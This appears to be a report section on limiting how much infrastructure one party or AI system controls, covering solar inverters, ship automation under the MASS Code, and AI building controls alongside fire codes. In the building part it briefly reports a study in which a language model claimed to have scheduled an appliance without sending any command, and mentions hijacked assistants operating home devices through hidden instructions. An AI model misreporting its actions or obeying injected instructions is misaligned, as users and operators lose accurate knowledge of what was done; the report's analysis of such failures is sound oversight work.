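Nobody publishes how much capacity each manufacturer can control. DNV started from shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023, about 350 GW in total, and assumed that each company could reach 70% of its inverters. For the six largest suppliers, that gives:

| Manufacturer | Home country | Shipped (GW) | 70% of shipments (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 |
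| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 |

By the same calculation, 13 companies are above 3 GW, which fits DNV's statement that over a dozen control significantly more than 3 GW. DNV also counts seven companies above 10 GW and 13 above 5 GW, but its published shipment figures give only six above 10 GW and 12 above 5 GW.

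These totals probably overstate what a company could switch off. Shipments up to 2023 were larger than the solar capacity installed in Europe in 2024, so some of the inverters were presumably in storage or had already been replaced. Many others are in large solar farms, where manufacturers usually lack direct access. Output is also far below capacity on a dull winter afternoon, and zero at night. But even if Huawei could reach only a tenth of the estimated 80 GW, that would still be well above 3 GW.

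Some lobbying uses higher figures. *Proposed amendments to the CSA2*, by ESMC, an association of European solar manufacturers, states that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, control remote access to 168 GW. That is the total capacity the two companies shipped, so the figure assumes they can reach every inverter. Applying DNV's 70% would reduce it to about 118 GW.

A software company can reach more inverters than a manufacturer can because it can serve many brands. Solarman, a third-party cloud platform for managing solar systems, has access to roughly 200 GW of solar capacity. Researchers at the security firm Bitdefender found flaws that would have let them take over any Solarman account.

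DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports that no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. DNV found no direct evidence of intentional back doors in the inverters it tested, but it noted that manufacturers often add extra communication links and document them poorly.

### Limits on who may control

DNV's main proposal is that the EU bar companies from remotely controlling aggregated devices above critical thresholds unless the companies are in the EU or another secure jurisdiction. It is modelled on EU data protection law, under which the Commission lists countries with adequate safeguards, including Japan, South Korea and the United States. A company elsewhere could propose its own safeguards for approval.

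The ban would also cover delayed control through firmware and software updates. Otherwise, a manufacturer barred from sending a shutdown command could send an update that shuts the inverter down at a later date. DNV doubts that outside experts could reliably find such code by reviewing each release, since a programmer can disguise it. DNV recommends protected hardware inside the inverter, so that even a malicious update could not change the functions that determine power output.

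Lithuania has the strictest law on such remote control. In November 2024, its parliament banned remote control of solar, wind and storage systems above 100 kW by manufacturers from high-risk countries. The ban took effect for new systems in May 2025 and for existing ones in May 2026. Owners can still buy Chinese inverters, but another company has to handle remote maintenance and updates. The size threshold exempts nearly all houses, so a manufacturer could in principle still control many small rooftop systems.

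On 4 May 2026, the European Commission confirmed that it would phase high-risk inverters out of EU-funded energy projects (Pacheco, *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The funding restriction covers suppliers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and extends to loans from the European Investment Bank. It also applies to battery storage (ESS News, *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*, 2026). Projects already in the pipeline could avoid it if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for a decision before 1 November (pv magazine, *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, 2026).

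This is a weaker limit on control than Lithuania's, because a privately funded solar farm can still install a Huawei inverter and leave Huawei's access in place. Abnett, Twidale and Chestney calculated in a June 2026 Reuters analysis, *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, that the restriction would affect at least 14 GW of new capacity a year, just over a fifth of EU installations.

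Stricter rules may follow. A proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act could allow a market-wide ban and, according to PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*, force the removal of equipment already in use. In September, a draft suggested targeting individual suppliers instead of countries (*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers*, 2026). That month, the Commission rejected calls to delay the phase-out of Chinese inverters (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). An expert group then recommended restrictions on components and software in every part of the solar market (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026). The EU was still discussing the options in late November.

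The United States has gone further on new products. Since 28 July 2026, it has restricted all new foreign-made inverter models unless the homeland security or defence department gives conditional approval, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

### Limits on how much anyone may control

All these measures depend on who the supplier is or where it operates, so none of them would stop SMA or Fronius from controlling several times 3 GW. A hacker who broke into either company would have the same reach as one who broke into a Chinese company of the same size.

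DNV proposes a separate limit for this problem, close to a direct cap on span of control. It argues that traditional power plants generally don't exceed 1.5 GW and have isolated control systems, which has naturally limited how much one system can affect. (Some nuclear plants are several times larger, so the historical limit was loose.) To preserve that separation, regulators would cap the capacity under any one control system or control centre, at a level DNV does not specify. A company could run more in total, but only through isolated systems with no common causes of failure.

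With a limit of 1.5 GW per system, Huawei's estimated 80 GW would need at least 54 separate systems and SMA's 21 GW would need 14. The condition that systems share no common cause of failure is very demanding if taken literally, because systems that run the same software share one. DNV therefore adds two measures that spread changes over time. Manufacturers would have to update inverters in batches, and some commands would take effect after random delays. If 3 GW disconnected over ten minutes instead of one second, the grid would lose 300 MW a minute, and other plants would have time to respond.

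Updating inverters in batches delays security patches. Suppose a manufacturer updates 20 GW of inverters in batches of 1 GW, one every three days. A faulty update that fails immediately would affect only 1 GW, but a security patch would take about two months to reach the last inverter. Batches also don't protect against a fault that appears only after every inverter has the update.

| Measure | Who may control | How much one party may control | Existing sites |
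|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's law | Excludes manufacturers from high-risk countries above 100 kW per site | No limit | Included since May 2026 |
| EU funding restriction | Doesn't regulate access; denies EU money to projects with certain suppliers' inverters | No limit | Not affected |
| DNV's location rule (proposed) | Only companies in secure jurisdictions, above a threshold | No limit for those companies | Possible through new gateways |
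| DNV's capacity cap (proposed) | Anyone | A maximum per control system | Depends on how regulators apply it |

### Objections and replies

Critics of the restrictions say nationality is the wrong test. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026), an opinion article, argues that attackers use the weakest path available, and that once they are inside a plant, the inverter's country of origin hardly matters. The best reply is that better security can't stop a manufacturer from misusing its own access. DNV gave such an attack the highest score for ease, because a manufacturer that cooperates already has full access to its inverters, but the lowest score for likelihood. It still takes the threat seriously, partly because a Chinese law requires companies to support national intelligence work. By DNV's scores, hackers who break into a manufacturer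 are at least as serious a risk, so a nationality rule deals with only part of the problem.

Replacing Chinese inverters with EU-made ones would add little to the cost of a large solar installation. Abnett and colleagues report that EU-made inverters cost 20% to 40% more, but inverters are only about 5% of the total cost, so the whole project would cost 1% to 2% more. Delays could be a bigger problem. The director of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, told Reuters that installations could fall by at least two-thirds over the next one to three years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects a 3% reduction in solar and storage installations across the EU between 2027 and 2030, according to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). European manufacturers say they can expand quickly, though they would also gain from the restrictions.

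Cutting remote access could also make the grid harder to run. Grid operators increasingly need to turn solar systems down when there is too much sun and too little demand, and inverters need security patches. DNV proposes letting only a regulated intermediary company start, stop or adjust the inverters, through a secure gateway at each site. The manufacturer could still monitor them and send updates, but the intermediary could cut that connection in an emergency. This would preserve these remote services, but many sites would need new equipment. An intermediary that served several brands could also control more capacity than any manufacturer does now, so it would need its own capacity cap.

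The hardest problem is the more than 200 GW of Chinese-made inverter capacity already in Europe. Inverters typically last 10 to 15 years, and DNV expected most of those in use in 2025 to be no more than five years old, so a rule that covers only new projects would take many years to reduce that total. DNV thinks gateways could work with most older inverters, and Lithuania's law already covers existing sites. EU officials described the funding restriction as a first step.

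### One AI model used by many operators

Suppose 400 companies each run 50 MW of solar farms and batteries, 20 GW in total, and each uses its own instance of the same AI model to decide when to sell power. The supplier releases an update that misreads a new price format as negative prices, so at noon every instance turns down its company's solar farms. No company controls more than 50 MW, and every command comes from an authorised account inside the company. The supplier owns no solar farms and may not know which of its customers do.

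This closely resembles a bad firmware update, and the shared model makes it a common-cause failure. A rule about nationality would not help if the supplier were in a secure jurisdiction. A cap on each control system would not help either, unless regulators counted all 400 instances as one. Releasing updates in batches would help, because the first companies to receive the new version would see the fault before the others installed it.

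An inverter manufacturer can send one command to its whole fleet in seconds. An AI supplier that only provides a model for customers to run on their own computers can't do that, and the customers may update at different times. If the supplier hosts the model in its own cloud, however, it can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once, so its position is much more like the manufacturer's.

Instances of an AI model may also make different mistakes if they have different data and instructions. This gives some protection, but companies in the same market often use the same prices and weather forecasts. A firmware fault usually affects only one manufacturer's products, but the same AI model can control Huawei, SMA and Fronius inverters. Buying equipment from several manufacturers would therefore not protect the grid from the model's mistakes.

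## Ships: onboard integration and shared control centres

An AI orchestrator's span of control can grow in two ways at sea. It can take on more functions aboard one ship, including propulsion, electrical power, ballast and navigation, and a shipping company may also want it to run several ships from one centre on shore. Some maritime rules specify which failures a ship must survive when one system controls several of its functions, but regulators so far rely mostly on case-by-case approval for centres that control several ships.

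### How a ship's systems depend on each other

On cruise ships and offshore vessels, diesel generators often feed one electrical network, which powers the propulsion motors, pumps and cabin lights. An integrated automation system links the controllers for this equipment and displays their data on common screens. One supplier may provide much of the equipment and automation. ABB's *Rules for engagement on ship cyber security* describes the company's role in ship power, energy distribution, control, automation and monitoring, and in the communication between them.

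Suppose a ship has four 3 MW generators, two of them running, and uses 5 MW. The navigation system calls for more speed to clear a busy channel, which takes another 2 MW. At the same moment, the ballast system requests two pumps of 0.4 MW each because the ship is leaning to one side. Total demand would be 7.8 MW, but the running generators can supply only 6 MW. The automation system's power management function starts a third generator, limits the motors until it is ready and delays the pumps. Without this coordination, the generators could overload and disconnect, and the ship would lose propulsion in the channel.

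An AI orchestrator with access to the voyage plan could do better still by starting the third generator ten minutes early and moving the ballast before the ship reached the channel.

The equipment can also fail together. In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off Norway with about 1,370 people on board, and drifted close to the rocks before the crew restarted an engine. Norwegian investigators found that the running engines had too little lubricating oil in their tanks for such rough seas. As the ship rolled and pitched, the oil pressure fell, and each engine's automatic protection shut it down. Separate controllers for each engine would not have helped, because all the tanks were low.

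### Dynamic positioning

Some of the clearest rules on shared failures at sea concern dynamic positioning, which keeps a vessel in place without anchors. A computer continuously calculates the force needed to stay put, using the wind, the vessel's heading and its position from satellites or acoustic beacons. It divides that force among several thrusters (propellers that can push in different directions). Drifting can tear the pipe that connects a drilling vessel to its well, or drag a diving support vessel's divers.

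The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defines three equipment classes in IMO's *Guidelines for vessels and units with dynamic positioning (DP) systems* (2017). They differ in which single failures a vessel must survive without losing position or heading:

| Single failure | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator, thruster or control computer stops | May lose position | Must hold position | Must hold position |
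| An operator makes one reasonably probable mistake | May lose position | Must hold position | Must hold position |
| A well-protected pipe or cable breaks | May lose position | Designers need not normally assume this | Must hold position |
| Fire or flooding disables everything in one compartment | May lose position | Designers need not assume this | Must hold position |

These guidelines are for vessels built on or after 9 June 2017. Vessels built between July 1994 and that date may keep following the earlier version, according to *Guidelines for vessels with dynamic positioning systems (MSC Circular 645)*, a page from IMCA, the marine contractors' trade association.

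The last row has a large effect on the ship's layout. A class 2 vessel can have all its generators in one engine room if no single breakdown stops too many of them. In a class 3 vessel, a fire could destroy that room, so the owner needs at least two engine rooms, separated by a wall that can withstand a fire for an hour. Below the waterline, the wall must also be watertight. The cables from both engine rooms can't simply run through the same compartment, because a fire there would cut off both.

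Class 2 also requires at least two control computers, and if one fails, another takes over automatically. Class 3 adds a backup in another room, behind its own fire-resistant wall and with its own source of position data. An operator switches to it by hand from the backup room, and the switch has to work even if the main system has failed.

Dividing the equipment also affects how much work the vessel can do. Suppose it has six thrusters that each provide 500 kilonewtons, or 3,000 in total, ignoring their direction. If the worst single failure stops three of them, 1,500 remain, so the vessel should stop work once the wind and current require more than that. If the designers divide the thrusters into three independent pairs, the worst failure leaves 2,000, and the vessel can work in rougher weather. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to separate systems, a reason that building or hospital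 operators often lack.

Class 2 and 3 vessels also run software called consequence analysis, which continually checks whether the vessel could hold its position if the worst failure happened now, and warns the operator if it could not. A hospital could use a similar check to warn staff, while its AI orchestrator is still working, if the hospital could not cope with losing it at that moment.

#### How the classes would apply to an AI

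If one AI commands every thruster, a single wrong command could push the vessel off position however many engine rooms it has. The guidelines were written with human operators in mind, but a wrong command from an AI is much like an operator's mistake. Under classes 2 and 3, such a mistake counts as a single failure if it is reasonably probable. If the AI's error were treated the same way, the designer would have to show that the vessel holds position despite it. One way would be to let the AI suggest a new position and leave the thrusters to the ordinary computers, which would reject any move of more than a few metres during drilling.

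An AI with the job of saving fuel would have a reason to connect a vessel's separate power systems. Crews can do this by closing circuit breakers called bus ties. Fewer generators can then run at a more efficient load, but a fault in one system can spread to the other. Class 2 vessels may operate with the bus ties closed if they open automatically when a fault occurs. In class 3 operations they should stay open unless the owner can show that a connected system is just as dependable. An AI that controls the bus ties could remove the separation without operating a thruster, so giving it that control calls for the same caution as letting it bypass a process plant's safety system.

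The classes are stricter about physical damage than about shared design mistakes. The guidelines don't require the redundant computers to run different software, so one programming error or one flaw in a shared AI model could affect the computers on both sides of a fireproof wall.

There is also no fixed list of jobs that need class 3. The owner and the customer normally agree on a class after considering what would happen if the vessel lost position, though a national authority can set it instead. This is similar to a consequence threshold, but with no numerical cutoff.

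### Rules for integrated systems

For ordinary ships, the main technical rules on control computers are E22, E26 and E27 from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). Its member societies set technical standards for most of the world's cargo fleet and inspect ships against them.

E22, titled "Computer-based systems" in IACS's *Requirements concerning electrical and electronic installations* (2023), sorts systems by how quickly a failure could become dangerous. Category I failures should not endanger anyone, category II failures could eventually do so, and category III failures could do so immediately. Propulsion control, steering, power management and class 2 or 3 dynamic positioning normally belong in category III. An orchestrator that could change the commands to any of these would presumably belong there too, even if most of its work was routine. A single hardware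 failure in a data link must not stop a category III system from working properly.

E22 also makes one organisation, usually the shipyard during construction, responsible for coordinating the suppliers. This matters for integrated systems because the suppliers may have tested their own products properly while nobody has tested them together.

The other two rules deal with cyber resilience and apply to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. IACS's *UR E27* (2023) covers individual systems, and its *UR E26* (2023) covers the whole ship. Under E26, designers divide the ship's systems into security zones, as designers of process plants do. Navigation and communication may not share a zone with machinery or cargo systems, and required safety functions need physically separate networks. The rule also covers connections from control systems to office, passenger and crew networks. An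 orchestrator that reads cargo emails and adjusts the ballast would use such a connection.

The crew must also be able to cut off a zone. *Maritime Cybersecurity*, from the American classification society ABS, lists network isolation among E26's requirements, along with local or manual operation and a fallback to a "minimal risk condition". If an orchestrator sent bad commands to the engines, engineers could disconnect its network and run the engines from local controls. This only helps if someone on board notices the problem and knows how to use those controls, which becomes less likely as crews shrink.

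None of the three rules limits how many functions one system may control, so an orchestrator could be given approved connections into every zone. But E26 makes the orchestrator easier to remove, and designers of buildings and hospitals could copy this feature at fairly low cost.

### One master for several ships

A ship's master, or captain, is legally responsible for the ship's safety. For centuries each ship has had its own master, normally on board. With autonomous ships, one person could command several from a remote operations centre on land.

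In April 2023, a joint working group of three IMO committees agreed in principle that a master at a remote centre may be responsible for several autonomous ships at the same time, under conditions to be decided later (IMO, *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*). Several delegations wanted exceptions for emergencies, congested waters and sensitive areas. These exceptions make sense if the main constraint is one person's attention, since a ship in the Singapore Strait may need a decision every few minutes, while one in mid-ocean may need none for hours.

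The group also held that only one centre may be responsible for a ship at any one time, although another centre could take over later in the voyage. This prevents two centres from sending the same ship contradictory orders.

The group didn't settle the conditions at its next session. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records agreement that a master can delegate certain tasks but not the overriding responsibility and authority. The group then considered its work plan complete and left further progress to the IMO's new code for autonomous ships.

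### What the MASS Code requires

The IMO adopted that code, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), in May 2026. It has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to its announcement of the Code (IMO, 2026).

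The Code sets no maximum number of ships per master or per centre. Several of its provisions nevertheless make it harder for a centre to add ships without anyone reconsidering the total:

| Subject | Provision | Effect when a centre adds ships |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates | Each ship requires a survey of the centre and its connection to that ship |
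| Staffing | Each ship has its own minimum staffing document, and one master plan covers watchkeeping for all of them | Every country that issued one of these documents has to approve the plan |
| Changes | Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review | The original safety case doesn't automatically extend to a larger fleet |
| Alerts | An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm | Operators get early notice of a possible common cause |

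The approving authority is normally the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A flag state can also write restrictions into a centre's record. The model form gives the number of control stations as an example of such a restriction, so a centre could have its own cap even though the Code contains none.

The master plan deals with part of the problem that the American grid rules leave open. If ten companies each hire the same centre to run one ship, the plan covers all ten ships, whoever owns them. But it would not cover an AI supplier whose software ran in ten separate centres.

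#### A limit in emergencies

Each ship must have one master responsible for it at any given time. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. A master on shore can therefore command several ships only while nobody is on them, which rules out most of today's fleet.

When an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. Suppose one master is responsible for six uncrewed ships and one of them catches fire. If "dedicated" means that the master works only on that ship, someone else has to take command of the other five. The new master should have enough time to understand each ship's situation first. If a faulty software update caused emergencies on all six ships at once, the centre would need six masters.

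This may be the Code's most demanding provision for a large fleet, though its wording leaves much for the flag state to decide. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, included draft wording that called for "a sufficient number" of dedicated operators. The adopted text omits those words and specifies no number or response time.

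#### Human oversight and redundancy

IMO's Code allows software to control a ship and to supervise other software, but a human master must always be responsible. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. They should always be "able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. The override for the navigation system should work immediately and be independent of that system. An override button that sent its request through the AI orchestrator would not meet this condition.

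Under the Code, other onboard systems should not endanger navigation, and the navigation system should coordinate with them to prevent conflicting commands. The Code treats some integration as necessary, as in the example of the ship that needed power for its motors and pumps at the same time.

Its redundancy provisions go further than those for dynamic positioning in that redundant subsystems should keep functions available even after "systemic or systematic failures". Systematic failures come from inadequate work processes, such as a mistake in writing or testing software. Systemic failures come from flaws in the system's structure, including unforeseen interactions. Taken literally, the provision seems to call for a backup that works differently from the main system, such as a simple program that slows the ship and keeps it away from land.

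The Code is more lenient about fire than dynamic positioning class 3. If a compartment directly linked to control of the ship burns, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state. A cargo ship in open water can usually stop safely, whereas a drilling vessel connected to a well has to stay where it is.

### Fallback states

A ship enters a fallback state when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, the description of what it can do and under which conditions. One broken component doesn't necessarily trigger this. Suppose an autonomous ship's cameras stop working in fog:

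1. The radar still detects other ships well enough, so the ship continues in what the Code calls a degraded state.
2. The satellite link fails too, and the operators can no longer supervise the ship. It is now outside its envelope.
3. The ship enters a predefined fallback state. It could slow down, turn towards open water and hold its position there.
4. If it can't hold position because a thruster fails, it activates a contingency plan, which might involve dropping anchor and calling a tug.

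The Code leaves the choice of fallback states to designers. They should assess the risks of each one and be able to test it, and some ships should have more than one independent state available at any time. The machinery should support these states even when the link to shore has failed. If the AI runs on a server in the remote centre, the ship therefore needs enough onboard control equipment to slow down and steer without the AI.

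Other provisions cover the loss of the centre itself. Its failure and later recovery should not endanger the ships or their surroundings. If someone hacks the centre, a separate mechanism should cut its communications and control, and the ships should enter a fallback state or accept control from another location.

A fallback state that is safe for one ship may be dangerous for a group. If a centre controls 12 ships spread across the Atlantic, they can all stop at once without much trouble, but if five of them stop in the same shipping lane, they could block each other's escape routes and force other traffic to swerve. The Code's risk assessment deals mainly with one ship and its systems, including events that affect several of those systems at once. The provision on a centre's failure gives a flag state reason to ask about the whole fleet, but nothing explicitly requires a test in which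 every ship stops together.

Operating experience is limited. According to the IMO, the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is still small, although more trials are succeeding. In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis reports that the autonomous container ship *Yara Birkeland* has operated under human supervision since 2022. Kasimatis says practical experience is still needed to settle several questions, including fallback arrangements and how to divide responsibility between ship, master and remote centre. The IMO plans to collect such experience before it writes the mandatory code.

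### When workload stops being the limit

Limits on how many ships one person may command depend mostly on how much one person can pay attention to. The Code's approval process includes a summary of how tasks are divided between people and machines, which should let the authorities evaluate the operators' workload.

Some invented numbers show why workload rises faster than the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention 10% of the time, at random. The chance that at least two ships need it at the same moment is

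1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that at least one ship has to wait is about 3% with three ships, 11% with six and 34% with 12, even though on average 12 ships create only slightly more work than one operator can handle.

An AI orchestrator could attend to all 12 at once if it had enough computing power and working links to the ships. The Code provides for sending the most important data first when a link slows down. A limit based on human workload therefore makes little sense for software in normal operation.

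The limit returns when the AI fails, because people may have to take over several ships at once. What matters then is how many ships the staff can make safe before something goes wrong. Suppose a centre has m operators, that an operator needs t minutes to understand a ship's situation and make it safe, and that each ship can stay in its fallback state for T minutes before it is in danger. The staff can then save

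m × (T ÷ t, rounded down)

Four operators who each need ten minutes per ship can save 12 ships if each ship can wait 30 minutes. If the ships can wait only 15 minutes, the operators can save four, because nobody has time to finish a second one. If the fallback state is safe for only five minutes, as it might be near rocks in a strong current, they can't save any.

This measure gives a good reason for the exceptions that delegations wanted in 2023. A ship can safely wait for less time in congested waters, so one centre could supervise many ships in mid-ocean but only a few near a port. An emergency can also keep an operator on the first ship for hours. Under the Code's emergency provision, the four operators might then handle only four ships, however long the others could wait.

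Regulators could test the capacity by switching off the AI for a whole simulated fleet, without warning, and timing how long the staff need to take over. Operators who rarely steer a ship would probably get slower at it, so a centre would have to repeat the test. A simple backup program on each ship could do part of the work, and would reduce the need for staff if it didn't share the orchestrator's software or data.

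Recovery capacity still doesn't reflect how much people depend on the ships. If the 12 ships carry most of an island's food and fuel, a week without them would be serious even if every ship reached safety. A better measure of that loss would be the share of essential supplies that depends on one orchestrator, much as the grid rules use megawatts. The MASS Code has no equivalent, because it covers the certification of ships and their control centres, not the losses on shore when ships stop.

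## Buildings: AI control beside independent fire systems

A building management system (BMS) links the controllers for heating, cooling and ventilation, and often those for lighting, door access and lifts, so that staff can monitor and adjust them from one place. A mistake in one of these systems usually wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable, but during a fire, the fans, doors and lifts affect whether people get out alive. Fire codes let the BMS share this equipment with the fire alarm system, as long as the fire system can take it over and faults elsewhere can't disable the alarm.

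A conventional building management system mostly follows schedules and fixed rules, such as starting the fans at 7:00. An AI layer can also use forecasts of weather, occupancy and electricity prices. According to New York University's School of Professional Studies, newer systems can cool a building ahead of a heatwave and reduce the number of lifts in service. An AI that controls both the cooling and the lifts is an orchestrator.

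Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) account for about 38% of building energy use worldwide, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, so even modest savings are worthwhile.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres more efficiently. Staff reviewed each recommendation and carried it out by hand. They found this took too much effort and asked whether the AI could get similar savings without them. Largely for that reason, Google let the system control the cooling directly in several data centres, as Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

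Every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to an AI in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence or that broke limits set by the operators, and chose the most efficient of the rest.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen actions against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

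If the AI violated a safety limit anyway, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time. Control then passed gradually to the ordinary on-site rules so that the equipment didn't change suddenly. The new code for autonomous ships calls for fallback states of this kind.

The reported energy saving rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao measured it against the data centres' efficiency before AI control, so some of it may reflect changes in weather or equipment. They kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

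Later trials in ordinary buildings saved less. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an AI tested by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane cut cooling energy by about 9% and 13% at two sites. Those savings were relative to Trane's existing control rules, and the AI kept the buildings comfortable about as reliably as those rules did, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The AI only chose setpoints for the existing controllers and handed control back when it could find no safe action. These figures are probably a better guide than 30% to what AI adds in a building that already has decent controls.

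### Products that advise and products that actuate

Suppliers now sell direct AI control as an ordinary feature. ABB (2022) advertised an AI, built by BrainBox AI, that runs a building's HVAC system with "no human interaction required". Trane has since bought BrainBox AI, and Trane Technologies says its own autonomous control uses "live equipment commands". Johnson Controls, another large supplier, has bought Nantum AI, whose software makes small airflow adjustments as people come and go, according to ABI Research.

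Cooling Post's *Trane targets smart buildings* reports that Trane sells AI Control, which adjusts equipment automatically, and ARIA, a conversational agent that mainly advises building staff and works in more than 14 languages. Trane claims that AI Control can cut heating and cooling costs by up to 25%.

These descriptions suggest that the AI which moves equipment is mostly numerical prediction and optimisation software, and that language models are mostly used to communicate with staff. Research on language models is consistent with this. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations* covers 66 peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2026, and none reports sustained use in a working building. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulations. One of those 12, on a hospital's chillers, is presented as a field study, although its methods section describes a simulation. Published research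 lags behind commercial practice, so the review may not include every deployment.

No study in the review gave a language model unsupervised control of anything dangerous to get wrong, such as emergency ventilation. But it also found that current prototypes lack the safeguards such control would need, including a layer that enforces limits on the model's commands and a hard-coded controller to fall back on. Google's data centres had versions of both in 2018, which researchers could have copied.

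Hidden instructions are a risk in buildings too. In 2025, security researchers showed that a hijacked AI assistant could operate devices in a home.

### Two experiments with language models

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in a real office in Yokohama in early 2024, with seven HVAC units and about 19 people on a typical day. Every two hours, GPT-4 received temperatures, estimated power use and the workers' comfort ratings, and it proposed a setpoint for each unit or proposed switching it off. The researchers ran each request ten times and used the most common answer. People then checked the settings and entered them on the thermostats, so the model could only advise.

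Electricity use fell by 47.9% compared with a fixed setting of 23°C, and comfort ratings improved by 26%. The result comes from 13 days in one winter, and the baseline was easy to beat because it didn't adapt to the workers. Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier two-month trial in which model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a mathematical model of the building, cut HVAC energy in a real office by 40%. The two offices aren't directly comparable, but much of the saving may be possible without a language model.

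The model also proposed different temperatures when given the same input, and the middle half of them typically spanned about 2°C. The version without a map of where people were sitting could switch off a unit in an occupied area because nobody there had sent a comfort rating. This error is minor in an office but would matter more in a hospital ward or a laboratory.

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on scheduling a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, using archived prices and no real appliances. On ordinary days, the models only had to find the cheapest schedule. In a second set of tests, the cheapest schedule conflicted with a deadline, a power limit or another constraint, or no valid schedule existed.

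| Model | Found the cheapest schedule on ordinary days | Handled the conflict tests correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini performed perfectly on ordinary days but broke a 9 kW power limit every time it applied. The charger uses 7.4 kW and the dishwasher 1.8 kW, so running them together takes 9.2 kW. Prompting the models to prioritize hard limits over cost helped some of them but made Llama worse.

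The most worrying errors were hard to see from the models' explanations. In one test, Claude and Gemini correctly described a 6:30 deadline, then committed a schedule that started half an hour too late to meet it. When Claude used an older way of issuing commands, it sometimes told the user it had scheduled an appliance when it had sent no command. Jonah and colleagues therefore want conventional software to check every schedule before any device moves. The stronger models now available would probably make fewer of these errors, but a building operator would still need to test a model on conflicts like these, because good results on ordinary days are weak evidence of how it will handle rare conflicts.

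### How fire codes treat shared systems

In the United States, building codes generally determine which buildings need a fire alarm, and the National Fire Protection Association's National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code (NFPA 72) covers how to install it (Moore, 2026, *What Codes Apply When Installing a Fire Alarm System?*). NFPA 72 allows a combination system, in which the fire alarm shares wiring, equipment or a control unit with other systems, such as security or building automation.

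*Points to Ponder* (Moore, 2013) sets out the conditions in the 2013 edition. The functions of other systems must not interfere with the fire alarm. A short circuit or broken wire in connected equipment must not block alarms or the commands that control fans and doors. Failures in the other systems must not impair the fire alarm, and neither must removing, replacing or maintaining their hardware or software. Updating a building's AI counts as replacing software, so the fire alarm has to keep working however badly the update goes. Aviation's partitioning rules similarly require protection that doesn't depend on a program working correctly.

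Committee text that NFPA (2020) published for the next edition also covers shared power. Where systems share communication pathways, it includes ways to disconnect equipment that isn't needed for life safety if the fire system would otherwise run short of power in an emergency.

Product standards support these rules. UL 864, the US standard for fire alarm control units, also covers smoke-control equipment, so a BMS controller that runs smoke control generally needs a fire listing. In Europe, EN 54-2 covers the fire panel, and EN 54-13 covers whether the parts of a fire system work together and whether an optional component could jeopardise the rest. California, which has used the 2025 edition of NFPA 72 since January 2026, requires equipment to be listed for the purpose it serves (Corada's *2025 California Standards for Accessible Design Guide* reproduces the amendment). A language model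 that decided which smoke fans to run would presumably have to be part of listed equipment, and frequent model updates would make that difficult.

A listing doesn't guarantee that a fire alarm is independent of the systems it shares a panel with. Security Sales & Integration's *When Alarm Contractors Can’t Comply with NFPA 72* claims that in one listed combination panel, a short circuit on the burglar alarm side also shuts down the fire alarm. This is one critic's account, but an inspector could check it by creating the short circuit.

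#### Which signals may pass

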